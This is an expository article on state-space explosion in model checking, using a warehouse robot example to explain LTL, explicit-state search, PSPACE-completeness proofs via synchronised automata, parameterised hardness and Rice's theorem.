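# State-space explosion and the worst-case hardness of model checking

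## States, transitions and how their number multiplies

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a system, such as a circuit, a communication protocol or a control program, can ever behave in a way its designers want to rule out. An engineer supplies a formal model of the system and a property, usually a formula of temporal logic, which deals with the order of events in time. A program called the model checker then examines every behaviour the model allows and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a run of the model that violates it. Merz's *Model Checking* works through a well-known success in detail, the analysis of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which is meant to let two parties on an insecure network verify each other's identity. The protocol had been public for some 17 years when model checking exposed a severe flaw in it. On Merz's small model,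 with two honest parties and an intruder who can store a single message, the model checker SPIN finds the attack in a fraction of a second.

Merz kept the model small because an exhaustive search has to deal with every state the system can reach, and the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. This growth is called the state-space explosion. Clarke calls it the field's major problem in *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture he gave with Emerson and Sifakis.

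The award honoured work that two groups did independently. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, in the United States, presented their method at a workshop in May 1981 and published it as *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (1982). J.P. Queille and Joseph Sifakis, in Grenoble, described theirs in a technical report in June 1981 and at a symposium in Turin in April 1982. According to Clarke's *The Birth of Model Checking*, the two groups used similar logics and algorithms and clearly separated the model from the formula, but Queille and Sifakis had no "until" operator and did not analyse the complexity of their algorithm. Gregor Bochmann had already published the idea of exploring reachable states, for communication protocols, in 1978, and Gerard Holzmann's verifier had found a real bug in AT&T switching software in November 1980. The two groups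 added a logic in which an engineer could write almost any requirement about events in time and have a machine check it. A student wrote the first implementation of Clarke and Emerson's algorithm, and they discovered that it was wrong while demonstrating it to Bochmann.

### A warehouse robot as a transition system

A warehouse might have one robot, five parcels and three doors. The robot is at one of 100 positions. Each parcel is in one of 20 places, such as a shelf slot, a packing table or the robot's tray. Each door is open or closed.

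A *state* is a complete assignment of values to everything the model tracks at one moment. For example, one state is "robot at position 17, parcels 1 to 4 on their shelves, parcel 5 on the packing table, doors 1 and 2 open, door 3 closed". Moving a single parcel gives a different state. This model leaves out battery charge and people in the aisles, so checking it cannot reveal anything about them. More generally, Merz points out that model checking always analyses an abstract model, and someone has to judge separately whether that model reflects the real system.

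A *transition system* is a set of states together with the start states and the steps allowed between states. Clarke and Lerda (2007), in *Model Checking*, give the example of an alarm clock with four states: off, on, ringing and snoozed. It has a step from ringing to snoozed but none from on to snoozed, because only a ringing alarm can be snoozed. Merz formally defines a transition system as a tuple (S, I, A, δ), where S is the set of states, I is the non-empty set of start states, A is a set of actions, and δ contains a triple (s, a, t) whenever action a can take the system from state s to state t. In the warehouse, the action "door 2 closes" leads from any state with door 2 open to the otherwise identical state with door 2 closed. Several steps can leave the same state, because the model does not fix whether the robot moves or a door closes next, and a model checker has to follow all of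 them.

A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in a start state and in which each later state follows from the one before by an allowed step. For example, a robot might be at position 17 with door 2 closed, then at position 17 with door 2 open, then at position 18. Merz defines runs as infinite, so a system that has stopped repeats its last state for ever.

A *component* is a part of a system that has its own local states. Door 2 is a component with two local states. The warehouse has nine components: the robot, five parcels and three doors.

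### Safety, liveness and linear temporal logic

A *safety property* is a requirement that the system never reaches a bad state, such as the robot standing in a doorway while the door is closed. A *liveness property* is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as parcel 3 arriving at the packing table.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact by treating a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A property is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a sequence in the set. Once the door has closed on the robot, nothing later can undo the violation, so a finite run is enough to show it. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence has at least one continuation in the set. A parcel still on its shelf after a million steps may yet arrive, so no finite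 run can refute the claim that it will. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Parcel 1 stays on its shelf until the robot gets there" splits into a safety part (the parcel does not leave before the robot arrives) and a liveness part (the robot arrives).

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such properties. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about concurrent programs. Its formulas combine statements about single states with a few operators about time. They also use the symbols ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "implies".

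| Operator | When it holds at a given point of a run | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| X p, "next" | p holds in the next state | X open2: door 2 is open one step from now |
| F p, "eventually" | p holds now or in some later state | F packed3: parcel 3 reaches the packing table |
| G p, "always" | p holds now and in all later states | G ¬(doorway2 ∧ closed2): door 2 is never closed while the robot stands in its doorway |
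| p U q, "until" | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that | shelf1 U robot1: parcel 1 stays on its shelf until the robot arrives, and the robot does arrive |
| p W q, "unless" | as for U, except that q may never come, in which case p holds for ever | closed3 W clear3: door 3 stays closed unless the aisle behind it becomes clear |

The operators can be nested. G(order3 → F packed3) means that every order for parcel 3 eventually leads to its delivery, and G F charger means that the robot visits its charger infinitely often. X and U are enough to define the others, since F p is short for "true U p" and G p for ¬F¬p.

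A system satisfies an LTL formula if all of its runs do. LTL therefore cannot express that something is merely possible, such as "from every reachable state, the robot *can* get back to its charger". Such statements need a branching-time logic, which can quantify over the system's possible futures from each state. Both founding papers used such logics.

### From 206 local states to 2.56 billion global states

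An engineer who describes the warehouse component by component has little to write down. The robot contributes 100 local states, the parcels 5 × 20 = 100 and the doors 3 × 2 = 6, which makes 206 in all. A global state, however, picks one local state for every component at once, and any choice for one component can go with any choice for the others. The numbers multiply:

100 × 20⁵ × 2³ = 100 × 3,200,000 × 8 = 2,560,000,000

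A second robot adds 100 local states to the description, bringing it to 306, but multiplies the number of global states by 100, to 256 billion. A fourth door, with only two local states, doubles the number of global states. In general, as Clarke notes in the Turing lecture, n processes with m states each can have mⁿ global states. Data has the same effect, since a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ states.

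These products are upper bounds, because some combinations may be impossible. If no two parcels can share a place, for example, the five parcels have 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 arrangements instead of 3,200,000, and the total falls by about 40 per cent, to about 1.49 billion. Adding one door would more than cancel this reduction. Such constraints also tend to fail when a design has a mistake in it. Merz observes that faulty systems commonly have many more reachable states than correct ones, because the error breaks the regularities that had kept the state space small.

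### Searching state by state

The most direct form of model checking, explicit-state search, generates the reachable states one at a time and stores each in a table. A fragment of the warehouse with six states shows how it works. The robot is at position 1 (left of a door), position 2 (in the doorway) or position 3 (right of the door), and the door is open or closed. The robot can move to a neighbouring position only while the door is open. The door can open or close at any time. The robot starts at position 1 with the door closed. The safety property to check is that the robot is never in the doorway with the door closed, so the bad state is (2, closed).

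Breadth-first search keeps a queue of states it has found but not yet examined. It takes the oldest one, works out all its successors, and adds any not already in the table to both the table and the queue.

| State examined | Successors | New in the table |
|---|---|---|
| (1, closed) | (1, open) | (1, open) |
| (1, open) | (1, closed), (2, open) | (2, open) |
| (2, open) | (1, open), (3, open), (2, closed) | (3, open), (2, closed) |

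The third row contains the bad state, so the search stops. The table also records the state from which the search reached each entry, so the program can follow these links backwards and print the counterexample: (1, closed), (1, open), (2, open), (2, closed). The door opens, the robot enters the doorway and the door closes on it. No shorter counterexample exists, because breadth-first search reaches states in order of distance from the start.

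The run shows the mistake in the model, which is that nothing prevents the door from closing on the robot. Suppose the designer changes the model so that the door closes only when the doorway is clear. A new search finds (1, closed), (1, open), (2, open), (3, open) and (3, closed), then ends because every successor is already in the table and the queue is empty. Since the search has covered all five reachable states without finding (2, closed), it proves that the repaired model is safe. Without the table, the program would go back and forth between (1, closed) and (1, open) for ever.

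Checking liveness takes more work. The repaired model still violates F(robot at position 3), because the door might open and close endlessly while the robot waits at position 1. This counterexample is infinite, but it can be described finitely as a path followed by a loop. Whenever a finite system violates an LTL formula, at least one violating run has this form. The usual algorithm translates the negation of the formula into an automaton that recognises exactly the violating runs, executes it in step with the system, and searches the combination for a suitable loop. A designer who considers the door's behaviour unrealistic can add a fairness condition, which limits the check to runs in which a chosen event happens infinitely often.

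The total running time is proportional to the number of system states multiplied by the size of the automaton. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but Merz points out that formulas are often short and that the number of system states is the limiting factor in practice. Branching-time formulas take less time to check. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gave an algorithm for them whose running time is linear in both the size of the state graph and the length of the formula.

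An algorithm that is linear in the number of states is practical only if that number is small enough. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994) reports that when Clarke, Emerson and Sistla first presented theirs in 1983, they tried it on a communication protocol with 20 states. Their model checker EMC, as Clarke recalls, could handle between 10,000 and 100,000 states at about 100 states per second. In the early 2000s Merz put the feasible range at one to ten million states. At EMC's speed, the warehouse's 2.56 billion states would take about 296 days, or 81 years with the second robot. Computers have improved enormously since then. By a rough calculation, a warehouse state fits in 35 bits (7 for the robot's position, 5 for each parcel, 1 for each door), or five bytes, so a bare table of all 2.56 billion states takes about 13 gigabytes, which a good desktop machine can hold. The table needs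 about 1.5 terabytes with two robots and about 180 terabytes with three.

### Complexity classes and the worst case

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs as the input gets longer. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a Boolean formula makes the formula true. Such a choice may be hard to find, but it is easy to check. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs of this kind. Whether a Boolean formula is true under *every* choice is a coNP question, because a single choice that makes the formula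 false proves that the answer is "no". PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with polynomial memory and any amount of time, and EXPTIME contains those that can be solved in exponential time.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it. Schmitz (2015), in *Basics of Model Checking*, gives an example that uses only the temporal operators "eventually" and "always". In warehouse terms, a robot passes n forks in a row, where going left at fork k means that variable k is true and going right means that it is false. The model needs only about 2n states but has 2ⁿ routes, one for each way of setting the variables. A temporal formula can require the route to eventually pass at least one of the branches named in each clause of a given Boolean formula. Some route meets this requirement exactly when the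 Boolean formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether *some* run satisfies a formula of this logic is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether *all* runs do is coNP-complete. The difficulty here comes from the number of routes, since the model has few states.

*Hierarchy Theorems* (Mayr, 2021) gives a chain of complexity classes that includes P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME, and coNP also lies between P and PSPACE. P is known to differ from EXPTIME, so at least one inclusion in this chain is strict, but nobody has proved which one. Most researchers believe that P differs from NP, NP from coNP, and PSPACE from both P and EXPTIME, but these remain conjectures. An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, while a PSPACE-complete problem has none only if P and PSPACE differ.

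*Undecidable* problems lie outside all these classes, because no algorithm for them always halts with the right answer. Checking a finite transition system is always decidable, because a search eventually runs out of new states, but checking a program with unbounded memory can be undecidable.

These classifications depend on what counts as the input. If the input is a complete list of global states and steps, breadth-first search can check a safety property in linear time, so the problem is in P. Engineers instead write descriptions like the one with 206 local states, and the same search can take time exponential in the length of the description. The problem is PSPACE-complete for systems given as a collection of components.

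That is a statement about the *worst case*, the hardest input of each length. It does not establish how often such inputs occur among the systems people actually build, and performance in practice can differ greatly from the worst case. Merz mentions MONA, a program that decides formulas of a logic more expressive than LTL. Its worst-case running time outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on up to any chosen height), but it performs "surprisingly well" on practical examples.

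## A Turing machine built from small automata: why model checking is PSPACE-complete

For the warehouse with one robot, the table of a breadth-first search takes about 13 gigabytes. Another algorithm uses less than a kilobyte of working memory to decide whether a bad state is reachable, though it would take impractically long. Such an algorithm exists for every system built from components, which puts model checking in the class PSPACE. Model checking is also as hard as any other problem in PSPACE, because small automata moving in step can simulate a computer with limited memory. A problem with both properties is called PSPACE-complete.

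### Components that move in step

*A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2002) describes a system as a *synchronised product* of components. Each step of a component has a label. The product can take a step with a given label only if every component can take a step with that label from its current local state. All the components then move at once.

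In the warehouse, the robot has a step labelled "robot passes door 2" from position 17 to position 18. Door 2 has a step with this label from "open" back to "open" but none from "closed", so a closed door blocks the robot. The parcels and the other doors are not involved, so each has a step with this label from every local state back to itself.

The reachability question for a product is whether some run leads from a given start state to a given target state. The input consists of the components alone, as in the description with 206 local states. A system is safe if the answer is "no" for every bad state. A PSPACE algorithm can swap its "yes" and "no" answers without using more memory, so checking safety is in PSPACE exactly when reachability is.

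### Finding a path without remembering it

A run through the warehouse may pass through billions of states, but checking that the run is valid requires storing only two at a time, the current state and the next one. Suppose an algorithm could always guess the right next state. It would begin at the start state, guess the next one, check that the components allow the step, erase the old state and repeat until it reached the target. A shortest run never visits the same state twice, so if the target is reachable, fewer than 2.56 billion steps are enough, and the algorithm would use a counter to stop at that limit. Two states at 35 bits each and a 32-bit counter take 102 bits.

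In *Complexity Results for Model Checking*, Cheng (1995) applies this argument to what he calls compact systems, which are descriptions from which a machine with polynomial memory can generate the states one by one, even if there are exponentially many. Synchronised automata and Petri nets are both examples. A Petri net models a system as tokens moving between places, and a net with n places and at most K tokens in each can have up to (K + 1)ⁿ states. The upper bound therefore does not depend on which of these notations an engineer uses.

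Real computers cannot guess, but the algorithm behind Savitch's theorem can try all the guesses in turn without keeping a list of those left. To find out whether state s can reach state t in at most 2ʲ steps, the algorithm tries every possible midpoint m. For each one, it checks whether s can reach m in at most 2ʲ⁻¹ steps and, if so, whether m can reach t in at most 2ʲ⁻¹ steps. It does both checks by the same method, and the second can reuse the memory of the first. After j halvings only single steps remain, which the algorithm can check directly.

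In the faulty door model, for example, the algorithm might check whether (1, closed) can reach (2, closed) in at most four steps. When it tries (2, open) as the midpoint, the first half succeeds through (1, open), and the second half is the single step in which the door closes on the robot. The algorithm returns "yes" without ever holding the whole run in memory.

The warehouse has fewer than 2³² states, so 32 halvings are enough. At each level the algorithm stores three states of 35 bits, for a total of 3,360 bits, or 420 bytes, plus a little bookkeeping. In general, a system whose states take b bits needs about b levels with 3b bits each, so the memory grows with the square of b. Each level may have to try 2.56 billion midpoints, with two questions for each, so the total can reach about 10³¹⁰ questions. This makes the algorithm far too slow to run on the warehouse, but it still proves that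 reachability for products is in PSPACE.

### A two-bit counter made of four automata

The proof of hardness uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that stands on one cell. It is always in one of finitely many control states. Each rule applies to a particular control state and symbol under the head, and specifies the symbol to write, the move of the head and the next control state. A Turing machine uses polynomial memory if the number of cells it uses is at most polynomial in the length of the input.

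The following machine has two cells and counts in binary. Cell 1 holds the ones digit and cell 2 holds the twos digit. The machine starts in the control state "add", with the head on cell 1 and zeros in both cells, and it accepts when the count overflows.

| Rule | Control state | Symbol read | Symbol written | Head | Next control state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | add | 0 | 1 | stays | add |
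| B | add | 1 | 0 | moves right | carry |
| C | carry | 0 | 1 | moves left | add |
| D | carry | 1 | 1 | stays | accept |

Demri and colleagues turn a machine with k cells into k + 2 components: one for each cell, one for the control state and one for the head position. The counter has two cells, so it becomes four components. Each cell has the local states 0 and 1, the control component has "add", "carry" and "accept", and the head component has the positions 1 and 2. The components have 9 local states in total, which combine into 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 global states.

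Each label pairs a rule with a head position. Label A1 means that the machine applies rule A with its head on cell 1. The component for cell 1 has an A1 step from 0 to 1 and none from 1. The control component has an A1 step from "add" to "add", and the head component has one from position 1 to position 1. The machine doesn't read or change cell 2 in this step, so that cell's component has A1 steps from 0 to 0 and from 1 to 1.

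In the start state all four components can take the A1 step. They cannot take B1, because cell 1 contains 0 and has no B1 step from there, and every label for position 2 fails because the head is at position 1. The product therefore has exactly one possible step, and it is the step the Turing machine would take. The same happens until the machine accepts:

| Label | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Control | Head |
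|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | add | 1 |
| A1 | 1 | 0 | add | 1 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | carry | 2 |
| C2 | 0 | 1 | add | 1 |
| A1 | 1 | 1 | add | 1 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | carry | 2 |
| D2 | 0 | 1 | accept | 2 |

These four components and the safety property "the control component never reaches *accept*" form an ordinary model-checking problem. A model checker would report a violation and give the machine's accepting computation as the counterexample. If the machine never accepted, the property would hold.

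The construction works for any number of cells, and the cells' start states encode the Turing machine's input. A machine with 100 cells, two symbols, 20 control states and 50 rules gives 102 components with 320 local states in total. It needs at most 5,000 labels, and the components together have about a million steps, so the description fits in an ordinary file. But the product has 2¹⁰⁰ × 20 × 100 global states, or about 2.5 × 10³³.

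For any problem in PSPACE and any input to it, a program can write out in polynomial time the components that imitate the machine for that problem. The machine accepts exactly if the control component can reach "accept". A polynomial-time algorithm for reachability in products would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. The construction needs a limit on the number of cells that is known in advance. Without one, whether the machine accepts becomes undecidable.

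The counter also shows how long counterexamples can get. With marks on its first and last cells and a few more rules, it can run on k cells and pass through all 2ᵏ possible tape contents before it accepts. On 100 cells, the shortest violation has more than 10³⁰ steps. No computer could print it, although Savitch's algorithm could use little memory to establish that it exists.

The translation also works in reverse, from automata to a Turing machine. Demri and colleagues write the local state of each component into one cell of the machine's tape. The machine guesses a label, updates the cells one by one, gets stuck if some component has no step with that label, and repeats this until it reaches the target. The hardness result still holds if only two components move at a time, if there are only two labels, or if each component has at most one step per label. It also holds if a run has to visit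 the target again and again, or if fairness conditions restrict the runs. Finding a plan that reaches a goal in a world described by components is also a reachability problem of this kind.

Concurrency has a similar effect on other kinds of verification. An engineer may check whether a detailed implementation's behaviours match those of a simpler specification, rather than checking a formula. Harel, Kupferman and Vardi (1997), in *On the complexity of verifying concurrent transition systems*, found that almost all the versions of this problem they studied are exponentially harder for concurrent systems than for sequential ones.

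### A short list of states with a hard formula

The difficulty of checking the counter comes entirely from the system, since the property "never reaches *accept*" is very simple. Linear temporal logic is a separate source of hardness, even when the input lists every global state and every step.

In 1985 Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli observed that LTL checking takes time at most proportional to |S| × 2^|φ|, where |S| is the size of the listed model and |φ| is the length of the formula. The exponential factor comes from the automaton that the usual algorithm builds from the formula. RWTH Aachen's *Complexity of LTL model checking* describes each state of this automaton as a record of which parts of the formula hold at the current point of the run.

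The formula shelf1 U robot1 requires parcel 1 to stay on its shelf until the robot arrives. Its three parts are shelf1, robot1 and the whole formula, and they allow eight combinations of true and false. Three of these contradict the meaning of "until". If the robot has arrived, the whole formula must be true, which rules out two combinations. If the parcel has left while the robot is still away, the formula must be false, which rules out another. The automaton needs the remaining five. A formula with m parts can have up to 2ᵐ combinations. Multiplying this by the number of states in a million-state model gives a bound of about a billion for a formula with 10 parts and about 10¹⁸ for one with 40.

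Sistla and Clarke (1985), in *The complexity of propositional linear temporal logics*, proved that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete even when the model's states are listed explicitly. Membership in PSPACE again follows by guessing a run, this time one that violates the formula and ends in a loop. Katoen (2019), in *Complexity of LTL Model Checking*, shows that the path to the loop needs at most |S| × 2ᶜ steps, where c is the number of subformulas and their negations, and that the loop needs at most |φ| times as many. These numbers are exponential, but a counter can store them in polynomially many bits.

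To prove hardness, RWTH Aachen again encodes a Turing machine, but differently. The model has to stay small, so it cannot have a state for every possible content of the tape. Instead, a run lists the tape's contents one cell at a time, then returns to the beginning and lists the next contents.

For the two-cell counter this takes 19 states. Three are checkpoints, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The run passes through one of eight states for cell 1 between checkpoints 0 and 1, and one of eight for cell 2 between checkpoints 1 and 2. Each cell state records the symbol in the cell and either the control state, if the head is there, or a star if it is elsewhere. The counter's start configuration is the lap 0, ⟨add, 0, 1⟩, 1, ⟨∗, 0, 2⟩, 2, where the last number in each bracket is the cell. A step then leads from checkpoint 2 back to checkpoint 0.

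The model lets a run choose anything at all, including tapes with two heads, so the formula has to enforce the rules of the machine. It fixes the first lap, requires exactly one head in each lap, requires each lap to follow from the one before and requires "accept" to appear eventually. One lap takes five steps, so the next content of a cell always comes exactly five steps after the current one. Rule A, for example, becomes

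G(⟨add, 0, 1⟩ → X X X X X ⟨add, 1, 1⟩).

Some run satisfies the complete formula if and only if the machine accepts. Both the model and the formula have size polynomial in the number of cells, so LTL model checking is PSPACE-hard even for models with few states.

Much more natural requirements can also be hard. Suppose an inspection robot should visit each of the 100 warehouse positions exactly once. For every position v, the requirement contains F v (the robot gets there) and G(v → X G ¬v) (once it has been there, it never comes back). Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamilton path problem, which is NP-complete for graphs in general. RWTH Aachen uses this problem to show that LTL model checking is at least coNP-hard. The model needs only one state for each position and one extra state where the run can stay after the tour.

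### Choosing a simpler logic

Engineers have built and successfully used LTL model checkers despite these results. Demri and Schnoebelen (2002), in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, asked why. The common explanation is that practical formulas are simple and rarely nest temporal operators more than two deep, or three when fairness is involved. For example, G ¬(doorway2 ∧ closed2) has one level, and G(order3 → F packed3) has two.

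Their results support this explanation only in part. LTL model checking is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete if formulas have no nesting, or if they nest freely but use only "eventually" and "always". Adding either "next" or "until" to those two operators makes it PSPACE-complete again. The formula for the counter makes it plausible that "next" has this effect, since it uses "next" to compare two successive tapes cell by cell. Deciding whether any run at all could satisfy a formula with "eventually" and "next" is already PSPACE-hard with two levels of nesting.

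Model checking with "eventually" and "next" also remains PSPACE-hard when formulas can use only one basic statement, which is true or false in each state. Demri and Schnoebelen replace each state of a model that has n basic statements with a row of 2n + 2 states. The single statement is true in the first two states, which marks the start of the row, and the pattern after them records which of the n statements held in the original state. They then translate the formula, replacing each basic statement with a check of the matching position in the row.

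The table compares the main logics. The mu-calculus defines properties by repeating a one-step condition until the result stops changing, and it can express everything that the branching-time logic CTL can. The LTL entries are for deciding whether *some* run satisfies the formula. For deciding whether *all* runs do, the NP-complete entries become coNP-complete and the PSPACE-complete entries stay the same.

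| Property language | Model listed state by state | Product of components |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability only | linear time | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | linear in the model and in the formula | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with only F and G | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL without nesting | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Full LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Mu-calculus | time at most about (\|φ\| × \|S\|)^\|φ\| | EXPTIME-complete |

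The choice of logic makes a large difference in the middle column and almost none in the right-hand one. Switching from LTL to CTL avoids a running time exponential in the length of the formula, but if the system is a product of components, known algorithms still take time exponential in the number of components in the worst case. The last entry, for the mu-calculus on products, is the only problem in the table known to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

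CTL* extends both CTL and LTL, allowing both path formulas and quantification over futures. Like LTL model checking, CTL* model checking is PSPACE-complete on models whose states are listed explicitly. Schnoebelen's *Model checking branching-time temporal logics* describes several logics between CTL and CTL* for which a model checker needs only a limited number of calls to a solver for NP problems.

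### Ten components of a hundred states

PSPACE-completeness measures a problem's difficulty relative to the length of the whole system description. Many systems consist of only a few large components, which might make the problem manageable. For any fixed k, a system of k components with n local states each has nᵏ global states. This number is polynomial in n, so search takes polynomial time.

Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed a theory for problems of this kind, called parameterised complexity. They call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where c is the same for every k. The function f may grow arbitrarily fast, but it depends only on k. A running time of nᵏ does not qualify, because the exponent grows with k. For example, finding a cycle through k nodes of a graph has a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm. Finding k nodes that are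 all connected to one another seems to have none, although both problems are NP-complete in the usual sense.

The table compares the two kinds of growth when each component has 100 local states, as a robot might in a warehouse with 100 positions. The right-hand column uses 2ᵏ × n² as an example of a fixed-parameter running time.

| Number of components | nᵏ with n = 100 | 2ᵏ × n² with n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
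| 3 | 1,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 (10²⁰) | 10,240,000 |

At a billion states per second, searching the three-robot system takes a thousandth of a second, and searching the ten-robot system takes about 3,200 years. An algorithm with the running time in the right-hand column would finish the ten-robot system in about a hundredth of a second. If the warehouse doubled to 200 positions, the ten-robot search would take 1,024 times as long, while the other algorithm would take four times as long.

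Demri and colleagues showed that reachability very probably has no algorithm of the second kind. Their proof uses the construction that turned the two-cell counter into four components. This construction always turns k cells into k + 2 components, so few cells give few components. Reachability for k components is therefore exactly as hard, in Downey and Fellows's sense, as deciding whether a Turing machine that may guess can accept using at most k cells.

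That problem is high up in Downey and Fellows's hierarchy of classes. The bottom class contains the fixed-parameter tractable problems. The next, W[1], plays a role similar to NP's, and theorists regard problems that are hard for it as intractable. Above it are several more classes, including AW[P], and then XP, which contains the problems that can be solved in time nᵏ. Reachability for k components is AW[P]-hard, so an f(k) × nᶜ algorithm for it would make AW[P] and all the classes below it equal to the bottom class, which few theorists expect.

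Model checking remains hard even when the property is short. Demri and colleagues also treated the length of the formula as a parameter, so that f could depend on it in any way, and found LTL checking exactly as hard as reachability. Even for a tiny fragment of LTL with only "next" and "or", which cannot express reachability, the problem is W[1]-complete. For the mu-calculus it is XP-complete. Since XP is known to be larger than the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems, an f(k) × nᶜ algorithm for the mu-calculus is impossible, without any unproved assumption. The same is true of deciding whether two states of a product are bisimilar, meaning that each can match every step of the other indefinitely.

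### How much the theorem rules out

No one has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm for reachability, CTL or LTL on products, since P and PSPACE might be equal. Even a proof that P and PSPACE differ would not show that model checking takes exponential time, because it would still allow a running time such as n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

A related conjecture, that NP differs from PSPACE, implies that some safe systems have no short certificate of safety, such as a proof, that a computer can check quickly. If every safe product of components had such a certificate, checking safety would be in NP. Because the problem is PSPACE-complete, NP and PSPACE would then be equal. If the conjecture is true, even a cleverer way of searching for proofs could not find short certificates for all safe systems.

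The theorem is also about the hardest products of each size, and size alone doesn't reliably indicate difficulty. Ten robots that each have 100 positions and never affect one another have 10²⁰ global states, but a program can find out whether they can all reach their targets by checking each robot separately, for a total of 1,000 local states. If the robots have to pass through shared doors in a certain order, they have at most the same number of global states, but the program can no longer just check them separately. The automata in the Turing machine construction interact as tightly as possible, since whether any cell may change depends at every step on the head and the control state.

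Such systems resemble real hardware, since a processor is also a control unit attached to a memory and has far too many possible states to list. But engineers usually have some reason to believe that a design works, and that reason may involve only a few of its components at a time. A model checker that can exploit the same structure may avoid most of the search.

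## Programs with unbounded memory: Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

The Turing machine made of small automata has a fixed number of tape cells. Most programming languages set no such limit, so a program can keep adding items to a list for as long as it runs, and a search through its states may never end. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that, for almost any question about what programs compute, no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. The simplest proof starts from an older result about whether programs stop.

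### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program P stops when it runs on a given input x. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm decides this correctly for every P and x. Suppose a program H did. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when run on its own code. D then runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D runs on its own code, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

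A program computes a function that gives an output for each input on which the program halts and has no value for the others. Programs with different code can compute the same function. A property of programs depends only on the function if programs that compute the same function either all have the property or all lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem states that for every non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. Rice (1953) stated the result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* for the sets of numbers that programs can list, but the version about functions is now the usual one.

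A warehouse controller, for example, might take a sensor report and return a list of commands. One command, *force_close*, closes a door even if a robot is standing in the doorway. The property to check is that the controller never outputs *force_close*, whatever the report. This property is non-trivial because some programs have it, such as one that always returns an empty list, and others don't, such as one that always returns a list containing *force_close*.

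Suppose a checker could decide this property for every program. To find out whether P stops on x, an engineer would write a controller Q that does the following with any sensor report:

1. Run P on x.
2. Return *force_close*.

If P stops on x, Q outputs *force_close* for every report. If P runs forever, Q never reaches its second line and outputs nothing. The checker's result for Q would therefore determine whether P stops on x. Since no algorithm can determine this for every P and x, the checker cannot exist.

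The same proof works for any other non-trivial property. Suppose a program that runs for ever on every input has the property, and let B be a program that lacks it. The engineer changes the second line of Q to "run B on the sensor report". Q now computes the same function as B if P stops, and the same function as the endless program if P does not. If the endless program lacks the property, the engineer chooses a B that has it, and each verdict then implies the opposite about whether P stops.

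P could be a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If the checker found Q safe, that would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

### What the theorem does not cover

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm for all programs, but it does not make any particular program impossible to verify. Rice noted that there will be "special methods for particular functions". For example, a controller consisting of the line "return an empty list" is obviously safe. Even the Goldbach controller might be verifiable if a mathematician proves the conjecture.

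Any fixed, reliable set of proof rules still fails to prove the safety of some safe program, though a stronger set may cover that program. If one set could prove the safety of every safe program, a machine could generate all possible proofs one after another while also running a given program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. It would eventually find either a proof of safety or a violation, which would make safety decidable, but safety is undecidable.

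The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of the code itself. A text search can establish whether a program contains the word *force_close*. If the language has no other way to issue the command, a program without that word is safe. The theorem doesn't apply to memory use either, since two programs can compute the same function with different amounts of memory. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College give the example of whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 tape cells on a given input. This is decidable because a machine that stays within 500 cells must eventually stop or repeat an earlier configuration.

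Questions about runs of bounded length are decidable too. A checker can find out whether a controller outputs *force_close* within 1,000 steps on a given report by running the controller for that many steps. To cover all reports, the checker needs to try only finitely many, because a program can read at most 1,000 symbols in 1,000 steps. With a two-symbol alphabet, that can still mean 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases.

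Restricting the programming language to programs that always stop is not enough to make their properties decidable, as a small change to Q shows. The new controller takes a number n and runs P on x for n steps. It returns *force_close* if P has stopped by then and an empty list otherwise. This controller stops on every input, but it returns *force_close* for some n if and only if P stops on x. Rice proved that non-trivial properties of a program's set of outputs remain undecidable for programs that always stop, and even for those that compute primitive recursive functions, which need only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. The difficulty comes from the infinite number of inputs, since for a single input, such as n = 5, running the controller shows whether it returns *force_close*.

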